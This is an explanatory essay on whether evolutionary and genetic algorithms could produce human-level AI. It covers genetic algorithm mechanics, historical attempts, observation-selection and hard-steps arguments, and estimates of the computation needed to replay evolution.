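# Could genetic algorithms lead to strong AI? Variation, selection and the missing embryo

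## What evolutionary search is, and how the question arose

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that imitates natural selection. It holds a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each of them, discards the poor ones, makes altered copies of the good ones, and repeats. Engineers have used the method to lay out circuits and to schedule jobs in factories. A far more ambitious proposal has accompanied it almost from the start. Natural evolution produced human intelligence, so artificial evolution on a computer might produce strong AI, which here means a machine that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. (The philosopher John Searle gave the same phrase a different sense, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. A machine could match human abilities whether or not Searle's thesis is true.)

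The proposal is appealing because it seems to let programmers create intelligence without understanding it. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a long-standing topic, have written that with enough computing power, a sufficiently complex evolutionary algorithm might produce even a superintelligence, without anyone needing a theory of intelligence or equipment for scanning a brain.

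### The loop, worked by hand

The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm, whose candidates are strings, usually of 0s and 1s. Mitchell (1995) gives the standard recipe in *Genetic Algorithms*. The program starts with a population of random strings and computes a score, called fitness, for each. It then selects two parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings, and may select the same string more than once. With some fixed probability, it cuts both parents at a random point and swaps their tails, which is called crossover or recombination. Next it flips each bit of the two offspring with a very small probability, perhaps one in a thousand, which is called mutation. The program repeats selection, crossover and mutation until it has as many offspring as there were strings in the old population, then replaces the old population with the offspring. Each pass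 is called a generation, and a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the task is to find the five-bit string that represents the number with the largest square. The answer is 11111, which is binary for 31 and has the square 961, but the program can use only the squares of the strings it has tried. It starts with four strings. The classroom worksheet *A Simple Genetic Algorithm* likens selection to spinning a weighted roulette wheel, where a string with 14.4 percent of the population's total fitness occupies 14.4 percent of the wheel. Four spins might turn out as follows.

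| String | Number | Fitness (its square) | Share of the wheel | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1 |

The string 01000 leaves no offspring. The string 01101 pairs with one copy of 11000, and the two swap tails after the fourth bit, producing 01100 (12) and 11001 (25). The other copy of 11000 pairs with 10011, and they swap tails after the second bit, producing 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). A mutation then flips the third bit of 10000, turning 16 into 20. The average fitness has risen from 292.5 to 474.5, and the best fitness from 576 to 729.

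The new leader, 11011, combines the good front half of one parent with the good back half of the other. Its sibling, 10000, got the two bad halves, as is usual in recombination. Mutation plays a smaller role. Of the four starting strings, only 01101 has a 1 in third place, and the wheel will miss that string in slightly more than half of all sets of four spins. After such a miss, swapping cannot produce 11111 unless a mutation restores the lost 1.

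Genetic algorithms borrow their terms from biology. The string is the genotype, the inherited description, and whatever the program builds from it is the phenotype. Here the phenotype is a number. In one of Mitchell's examples, the genotype is a string of 200 bits, with every two bits encoding a move (forward, backward, left or right), and the phenotype is a robot's walk of 100 steps through a room. The fitness function turns a phenotype into a score; for the robot, it measures how far from the exit the walk ends. In most practical uses, the step from genotype to phenotype is short. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, noted that when the problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, the genotype may be the list of cities in order.

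Researchers often picture the search as a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype is a location, its fitness is the height of the ground, and a small mutation is a short step. The toy problem's landscape is easy to climb because changing any 0 to a 1 increases the number, so a series of single improvements leads from any string to the only peak. Other landscapes have many low peaks where a population can get stuck, or wide plains where neighbouring genotypes all score the same and fitness can't guide the search.

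Evolutionary algorithms differ mainly in what they evolve. Genetic algorithms evolve strings by mutation and recombination. Genetic programming evolves computer programs. Evolution strategies evolve lists of real numbers by adding small random amounts to them. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel devised this method in Germany in the 1960s for problems in fluid dynamics. Neuroevolution evolves the connection strengths (weights) of neural networks, their wiring, or the rules by which they learn.

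### From Turing to Koza

The comparison between building a mind and evolving one is older than any of these methods. Turing (1950) made it in the paper that proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program able to play the game. To find a quicker way, he suggested programming the mind of a child, which he hoped would contain little mechanism, and then educating it.

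Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than natural evolution because an experimenter who had traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it, rather than wait for one to arise by chance.

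In Turing's version, an intelligent person does the scoring and proposes the changes. Later evolutionary algorithms normally remove the person from both roles, and much of the trouble that follows comes from this.

Richard Friedberg, a medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, was among the first to try. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he thought that people must either describe activities such as translation exactly enough to program them, or find a machine that doesn't need exact instructions. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple imaginary computer called Herman, which ran programs of 64 instructions. One routine set a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits, and recorded whether Herman succeeded. Another altered the instructions at random and favoured those that had appeared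 in successful programs. His method used no population or recombination, so it was only a forerunner of genetic programming.

Herman learned some of the tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was not satisfied with how it had succeeded, and that he was as far from the final goal as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was from radio. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper on ways to shorten the process, reports in its abstract several hundred thousand errors before the first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. It estimates that a task made of two such parts would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing.

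To see the reasoning behind that estimate, suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing the first part of a task and, independently, the same chance of doing the second. Its chance of doing both is one in 90 billion. A search faces those odds if a program that does only one part scores no better than one that does neither. But if the score rewards the half-solution, and later changes leave it intact, the search can find one part and then the other in roughly 600,000 trials. Evolutionary search depends on partial solutions being rewarded and preserved in this way.

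John Holland, at the University of Michigan, introduced the genetic algorithm in the 1960s. He was first interested in adaptation in nature, and his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented the algorithm as an abstraction of biological evolution, with populations of "chromosomes", crossover and a mathematical theory of how they adapt. In the early 1990s John Koza became the leading advocate of genetic programming. He used Lisp, in which a program is a tree of nested expressions, so crossover could swap whole branches between two programs. The result is a well-formed program, though not always a useful one.

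By the end of that decade, genetic algorithms were an established engineering tool, but Toffoli thought their role was modest compared with what people had expected of a method inspired by evolution. He did not think faster computers would close the gap.

### The quarrel over Deutsch's essay

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, argued in the 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or strong AI as used here) had made no progress in six decades. He dismissed evolutionary algorithms in one sentence, on the grounds that nobody can automate the Turing test without first knowing how to write an AGI, because the judges of a program must themselves have the ability they are looking for.

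LessWrong readers discussed this in the thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One thought much of Deutsch's essay was mistaken but agreed with its practical point that an evolutionary search would have to test millions of candidate programs against human beings, and no computer could do that internally unless it already had an AGI. Another argued more generally that a genetic algorithm working on a population of code would be unlikely to produce a program that passes the Turing test, because each step requires some measure of which programs are more or less likely to pass.

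A third participant replied that there is "one case of it working", the biological evolution of humans, and that passing the Turing test was never its goal. The commenter also argued that the search doesn't need a perfect judge, since any score that carries some information about progress might be enough. They suggested starting with games such as Go and poker, or with simulated hunting and social manoeuvring, and, more speculatively, with programs that compete to predict whether other programs will ever halt. The sceptic answered that the claim had been about modern humans working with modern programming languages, and added that it was wrong to equate historical evolution with genetic algorithms "for somewhat subtle technical reasons", which are not given in the thread.

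Human evolution is a counterexample to Deutsch's sentence if the sentence is a claim about all evolutionary processes, since no judge with human abilities presided over it. The example helps much less if the goal is to produce intelligence on purpose. Toffoli had made the relevant point about the cheetah, which looks in hindsight like a design for speed. Evolution was not directed at speed, and an advantage in stealth or metabolism would have served as well. Toffoli wrote that expecting the same process to deliver a specified marvel on demand is a kind of statistical fallacy.

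This exchange mixes three separate doubts. One is about variation. Computer code is brittle, so a random change to a working program is far more likely to break it than to improve it. If useful mutations hardly ever occur, selection has almost nothing to choose from, however good the fitness test is.

Another difficulty is choosing the fitness function, which scores each candidate. Toffoli asked the reader to imagine evolving a camera. A fitness function that checks only whether a candidate takes photographs doesn't reward a lens or a shutter on its own, so the search has no guidance until it produces a working camera. A function that rewards the intermediate stages has to contain much of the knowledge an engineer would need to design the camera directly. The difficulty looks worse for general intelligence, because there is no agreed list of intermediate stages.

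The remaining doubt is about development, the process by which an embryo grows a brain under the genome's influence. Toffoli noted that the scheme Holland took from genetics includes chromosomes but leaves out development, with the fitness function standing in for the organism's whole life. The forum came near the subject only once. Deutsch had argued that whatever makes humans capable of general thought must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. The link post that opened the thread objected that this would be false if the mother helped shape the foetus's brain by controlling its gene expression. Code's lack of a developmental process may also partly explain why it mutates badly, if growth turns random genetic changes into coordinated changes in the body.

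Meanwhile, a model built by other methods passed a version of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and then said which was the human. They judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36 percent of the time when it had only minimal instructions. Five minutes of chat falls far short of strong AI, but the result bears on Deutsch's sentence because no genetic algorithm produced GPT-4.5 and its developers did not need an automated Turing judge to train it. Today's general-purpose models are trained by gradient descent on human-made data. A procedure calculates how each of a network's weights contributes to its errors in, say, predicting the next word of a text, and adjusts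 all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Predicting text supplies a score at every step, and the text already contains the ability in question because people wrote it. Since gradient descent reached broad ability first, the open questions about evolution are whether it could have got there without that stock of human writing, and whether it still adds something to systems that have it.

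## The argument from natural evolution and what it would cost to repeat

The forum commenter who called human evolution the "one case of it working" was repeating an argument several decades old. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made it from 1976 onwards, comparing intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

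Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two arguments in this reasoning, which share their first two premises and then differ. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, and add the premise that doing so was "non-hard", meaning that evolution does not need extraordinary luck to produce it on a planet like Earth.

In the argument from problem difficulty, if human-level intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers either, so they will probably achieve it before long, by one method or another. The reasoning is that if a blind search could find an algorithm that yields human-level intelligence, such algorithms cannot be too rare or too isolated in the space of possible algorithms.

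According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat on a human timescale all the selection that natural evolution applied. The conclusion is that running genetic algorithms on these computers will produce results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

In the version about problem difficulty, the doubtful step is inferring that engineers can solve a problem because evolution did. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern civilisation, because people have theory, planning and foresight. On this view, evolution's success sets an upper bound on how hard a problem can be for people, but the bound does not always hold. Yudkowsky (2007), though mostly scathing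 about natural selection in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, concedes that engineers cannot build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Shulman and Bostrom add that confidence in engineers has to come from evidence outside the argument. Anyone with enough of that evidence would not need the argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution cannot.

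Engineers have since come a long way using gradient descent rather than evolution, so the version of the argument relevant to genetic algorithms is the one about repeating evolution. It holds only if evolution's success was not a fluke and someone could afford the computing.

### The observation selection effect

Bats and dolphins have sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, an observer on a typical inhabited planet would not expect to find it there, so its presence on Earth is some evidence that it is reasonably easy to evolve. Shulman uses this example to show why the same reasoning fails for intelligence. Observers always find intelligence on their home planet, however hard it is to evolve, because without it they would not exist.

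Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Because of the observation selection effect, every civilisation in either scenario finds that evolution produced intelligence in its own past.

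The effect matters for estimating how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. If Hard Intelligence is true, an engineer who faithfully simulated the history of one planet would almost certainly not get intelligence, and would have to simulate an enormous number of planets before it evolved on one of them.

### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this kind of bias. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading proposals with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of these people, who knows the set-up, learns that their room is among the first ten. How likely should this person think it is that the coin landed heads?

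Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, which here means everyone God created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. The room number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) also treats one's existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Before learning the room number, the person should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two adjustments cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

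SSA and SIA lead to different conclusions about evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member in both scenarios comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so under SSA the existence of humans is not evidence for either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. Under SIA, the non-hard scenario becomes more probable because it contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. It would remain far more probable even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one.

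SIA does set some limits on how easy intelligence can be. It counts only observers whose observations match those of humans, who arrived after 4.5 billion years and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, fewer civilisations would be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rarer than once per solar system, but the probability of Hard Intelligence is still negligible.

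Many will distrust such a strong conclusion about biology because it rests on almost no biological evidence. SIA has other consequences like this. For example, anyone who assigns any positive probability, however small, to the world containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does. Defenders of SIA accept this. For anyone who doesn't accept SIA, the evolutionary argument depends on details of Earth's history that the selection effect does not bias.

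### What octopuses, crows and dates can show

Under SSA, anything that human-level intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among the observer's ancestors, but it need not have evolved again or in another branch of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

The most striking case is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have a large central nervous system for their body size and good memory, and they make some use of tools. Crows, which split from the human lineage about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift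 a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from it about 100 million years ago, show abilities that some researchers compare with those of great apes. Complex learning and tool use therefore evolved several times among the descendants of that wormlike ancestor, which is strong evidence against any theory that there was an enormous obstacle to evolving a crow's brain from the first nervous systems.

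Shulman and Bostrom see limits to this evidence. An octopus brain may run on principles that do not extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for anything else. The lineages also share a history, which may include the lucky step that made intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Intelligent animals might all depend on some equally obscure inheritance. The shared luck could also have come later. If large-brained birds and mammals could flourish only after the dinosaurs went extinct, then crows, elephants and humans all depended on the same asteroid impact, though this explains the octopus less well.

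No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, and no other hominin species survives.

The timing of evolution on Earth provides a second kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligent observers took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is of the same order as the planet's habitable lifetime. Carter put that lifetime at 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun, while later estimates are between 5 and 6 billion. The match looks like a coincidence, because nothing obvious links the pace of biology to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, observers should find themselves on a young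 planet. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, the match would be a fluke. But if it usually takes far longer, then on the few planets where it does evolve, it must appear before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and will often appear late. Carter chose this last explanation and inferred that intelligent life is rare.

In Carter's model, the delay comes from a small number of "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) defines a hard step as an essential step that is unlikely to happen in the time available. He leaves open whether the origin of life was one of them, or whether life starts easily and the hard steps come afterwards.

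The economist Robin Hanson uses an analogy to explain how such steps would look in the record. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and the public hears only about successful attempts. In those attempts, the two easy locks open quickly, and the other three each take about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour or a little more. A lock that needs far longer than an hour on average is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so the time at which it opened gives almost no information about how hard it was. In successful attempts, a lock that needs a million years on average would take about as long as one that needs 100 hours.

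The time left over at the end also tends to be about as long as the gaps between hard steps, so we can use it to estimate how many there were. Earth had used up about 80 percent of its habitable period when humans appeared. In the simplest version of the model, among planets where all *n* hard steps occur, the share that finish them this early is 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times. For seven steps that is 21 percent, which is Hanson's figure. For a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion. Earth's history therefore can't include hundreds of lucky steps in a row, and luck can't have sped up the evolution of brains at every stage. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step fits into the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. The same dates are evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, since it should then have appeared sooner.

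We cannot detect every kind of luck from the dates of evolutionary events. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on any planet with animals, but whichever design comes first takes over, and most designs never scale up to human level. Observers would then arise only on planets that got a good design, and the timetable there would look ordinary. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility in a footnote, and it is a serious gap in the argument that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

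### The dispute over hard steps

Carter's model treats Earth's environment as constant. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, object that Earth was unfit for humans during most of its history. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, 91 percent of the way through Earth's history to date. Animals and complex cells also needed oxygen, but far less. The billions of years the air took to become breathable may explain why humans appeared late, without any need for an improbable event.

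The usual candidates for hard steps look improbable because each seems to have happened only once, whereas image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why an event might look unique. One is that extinction can erase the parallel cases. Land plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know. Another possibility is that the first lineage to acquire an ability may occupy the niche and shut out later arrivals, or change the environment so that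 the event cannot recur. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis ended the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that slow changes to the planet delayed evolution but keeps the hard steps. In the original model, *n* hard steps are, on average, evenly spaced through a habitable period *t*, so the last one falls on average at *nt*/(*n* + 1). If *t* is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80 percent of the way through, the best fit is four steps. Watson then adds waiting periods during which the next step cannot happen, such as the time oxygen took to build up after photosynthesis began. The average date of the last step becomes (*nt* + *D*)/(*n* + 1), where *D* is the total wait. A wait of 1.5 billion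 years lowers the best fit to between two and three steps. Watson's candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably the complex cell, and the combination of traits that separates humans from their nearest relatives.

Astronomers may eventually learn whether photosynthesis was a hard step in evolution. If many planets around other stars have oxygen-rich atmospheres with traces of methane, a combination that suggests active photosynthesis, then it was not a hard step.

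Much of the dispute is irrelevant to artificial evolution, because a programmer does not have to evolve photosynthesis or the complex cell, and computers do not need to wait for oxygen. The relevant step is the last item on Watson's list. If the passage from clever ape to human was a fluke, a faithful simulation of evolution would usually stall at the level of a chimpanzee or a crow. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was, because tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other species, and because humans may have driven out rival hominins that were on the same path. The timing models are consistent with one hard step in that stretch but cannot show whether there was one. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to assume that the passage was not hard, but this is well short of established.

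### The cost of replaying evolution

If the premise is true, the next question is how much computing a replay would take. Shulman and Bostrom first narrow evolution's task to the part an engineer would need. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so earlier evolution can be left out. They then count neurons rather than animals, because the fitness test usually takes the most computing in an evolutionary algorithm. For intelligence, that test plausibly means simulating a brain as it develops, learns and acts.

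The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. Many small insects have only a few thousand neurons, but the estimate is generous and assumes that each has as many as a fruit fly, 10⁵, for a total of 10²⁴. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans add very little to this total because there were fewer than 10 million of them before agriculture, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

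To replay a billion years in one year, a computer must run these neurons a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to running 10³⁴ neurons in real time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, so the replay needs 10³⁷ operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. Using a more or less detailed neuron model changes this figure a great deal.

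| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic, with many compartments per cell | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

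Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range matches the most detailed models, but the bottom doesn't match anything they quote. Their least computationally demanding models use about one operation per neuron per second, which gives a total of 10³⁴. A total of 10³¹ would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes, so the low end should probably be 10³⁴.

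The correction makes the argument from evolutionary algorithms slightly weaker still. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that pace, it would take about a century to get from 10¹⁶ to 10³¹ operations per second, 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and 140 years to reach 10³⁷.

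Ajeya Cotra produced a lower figure in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with several quantities from biology, which Cotra called anchors. The evolution anchor, the highest of them, is about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any one time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm, some 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second, which Cotra multiplied by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. The result is about 3,000 times lower than the table's total for simple neurons. A nematode has only around 300 neurons, so Cotra's animals have about a thirtieth as many neurons in all, and each neuron needs about a thirtieth as much computation. The rest of the difference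 comes from the shorter history Cotra used.

All these totals assume that one replay would be enough, which may be false if evolution was lucky. They also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and a physically realistic environment, which nature supplied. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only at the speed of real life, and important developments might take millions of years. Counting only from the first neuron may also make the totals too low. The computer scientist Eric Baum, who very roughly estimated that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, regards the organisation of the genome itself as an evolved representation that made later search easier, and much of that organisation is older than brains.

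### What an engineer could save

Much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, have evolved against each other throughout the history of animals. Even where cleverness helps, selection often works against a bigger brain because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer who wanted intelligence could remove disease, hunger and early death from the simulation and select for problem-solving alone.

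Evolution's search is also wasteful. It keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It gets stuck on local peaks of the fitness landscape that a person might notice and avoid. A designed series of tests, each a little harder than the last, could provide the smooth slope that nature seldom does.

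Tests could also be far shorter than an animal's life, since judging its competence may not require simulating every neuron from birth to death. The test environment may not need to resemble nature either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest abstract worlds, such as games or theorem-proving, designed to favour general reasoning over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving general intelligence is the one that imitates nature most closely. They have no experiment to settle the point, and a sceptic might answer that general intelligence evolves only in something like the real world.

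Together these savings could be enormous, but nobody knows their size. Shulman and Bostrom say they might amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce the requirement from 10³⁷ operations per second to 10³², 10²⁷ or 10¹². No foreseeable machine could perform 10³² operations per second, but a laptop can perform 10¹².

This seems hard to narrow down in advance. The savings overlap, so multiplying them would count some of them twice. For example, a simulation without parasites has already removed many of the early deaths. Nobody has written a test for general intelligence, so the benefit of a better test is unknown. The gain from better mutations depends on the shape of a fitness landscape that nobody has explored. A direct measurement would require evolving a general intelligence and adding up the computation used. Estimates of this kind have nevertheless remained in the debate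 for a long time, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later drew on them when asking why nobody evolves complex software.

### Speed limits on selection

Population genetics offers a different way to check how much selection can achieve in each generation. If carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the rest of the population, the mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. Most such mutations disappear by chance while only a few animals carry them. One that does spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The gene multiplies by 1 + *s* each generation, so it needs about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to become common and about as long again to replace the last of the other variants.

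In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which is large by natural standards, has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. If it succeeds, it takes 768 generations to spread in a population of 100,000 and 875 in one of 500,000, so population size makes little difference to the spreading time. The wait for the mutation to arise can be longer. In a population of a million, with a copying error rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation, a particular change occurs about once in a hundred generations. Since each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that does is nearly 1,700 generations.

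Adaptations with several parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. In practice, B spreads only after A is common.

These figures describe weak selection among slow-breeding animals. A computer can run a generation in a fraction of a second and select much more harshly. In the five-bit example, the string 11000 was almost twice as fit as the average, and Mitchell's typical runs lasted only 50 to 500 generations. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that 768 rounds of testing may be well worth running if each round takes little computation. The number of generations is a smaller obstacle than the computation needed for each fitness test.

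A related limit is how much information selection can add to a gene pool. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, measures selection in bits, where one bit is the power to eliminate half of the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has halved the number three times, or 3 bits. For mammals, he puts the gain at no more than 1 bit per generation. At 20 years per generation, the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees contain about 300,000 generations, so by this estimate selection could have added at most 300,000 bits to the human line, or under 40 kilobytes. That would make the final stretch of human evolution a small edit to an existing design, though a small edit can still be very hard to find.

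The physicist David MacKay reached a different result for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, the genome is a string of *G* bits, and fitness is the number of correct bits. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation, while with recombination it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

In a well-mixed population whose genomes each have a million bits, about half of them correct, the number of correct bits varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 500. If only the better half of the population breeds, the average rises by about 400 bits in one generation. Recombination then shuffles the surviving bits into new combinations, which restores the variation for the next round of selection without lowering the average. A population without recombination must get its variation from mutation, and once a genome is mostly correct, most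 mutations make it worse.

MacKay's faster limit assumes that fitness is additive, meaning that each correct bit is worth the same whatever the other bits are. Recombination worked well on the toy problem, in which more 1s always meant a bigger number, for much the same reason. But real genes often work only in combination with others, and so do instructions in a program. Exchanging pieces between two good genomes can then ruin both, and the square root of *G* can't be used to predict what a real search would achieve.

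### Beside the cost of training a language model

A useful yardstick for a very large training run is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, counts a model as a frontier model. This is a total, so it can be compared with the totals for evolution. The replay with simple neurons, at 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, would take about three billion billion times as many. Cotra's evolution anchor is a million billion times the threshold. To bring the simple-neuron replay down to 10²⁶ operations, an engineer would have to cut the computation by between 18 and 19 orders of magnitude, which is within the range of 5 to 25 that Shulman and Bostrom were unable to narrow.

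The comparison unfairly favors gradient descent, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Human researchers also designed the network and the training method, and the 10²⁶ operations do not include that work. A population of simple simulated brains, evolving from scratch, would start with none of this. Engineers could let the population learn from human text too, but then they would no longer be repeating what evolution did.

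The observation selection effect does not bias the evidence from language models as it does the evidence from evolution, because humans would be here to ask the question whether or not engineers had succeeded. The success of language models shows that broad ability can exist in a system quite unlike a brain, but not how hard such ability is to reach without human text to learn from.

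## Why mutating program code seldom yields complex programs

Even unlimited computing power would not make artificial evolution work if useful mutations almost never occurred. Random changes to DNA have evidently been useful often enough to produce brains, but most programmers expect random changes to code to do only harm. Genetic programming tests that expectation.

### How programs mutate and recombine

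Genetic programming uses the same loop as a genetic algorithm but scores each candidate program by running it. The user supplies test cases, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, and a program's fitness depends on how close its outputs are to the correct ones. The user also chooses which operations, variables and constants a program may contain.

In the version Koza championed, each program is a tree. Suppose the task is to find a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. One candidate is *x* · *x* + 1, whose tree has the plus sign at the top, the multiplication on one branch and the 1 on the other. It outputs 2, 5 and 10, so its errors add up to 3. Another candidate, 5 · *x* − 3, outputs 2, 7 and 12, for a total error of 1.

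Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and swaps the branches that start there. If it picks the 1 in the first formula and the *x* in the second, the children are *x* · *x* + *x* and 5 · 1 − 3. The first is right every time, and the second always outputs 2. Each tree has five nodes, so there are 25 possible swaps, and this is the only one that produces a child better than both parents. Swapping *x* · *x* for 5 · *x* gives two children with errors of 13 and 15. Point mutation changes a single node, such as a plus into a minus, while subtree mutation replaces a whole branch with a new random one.

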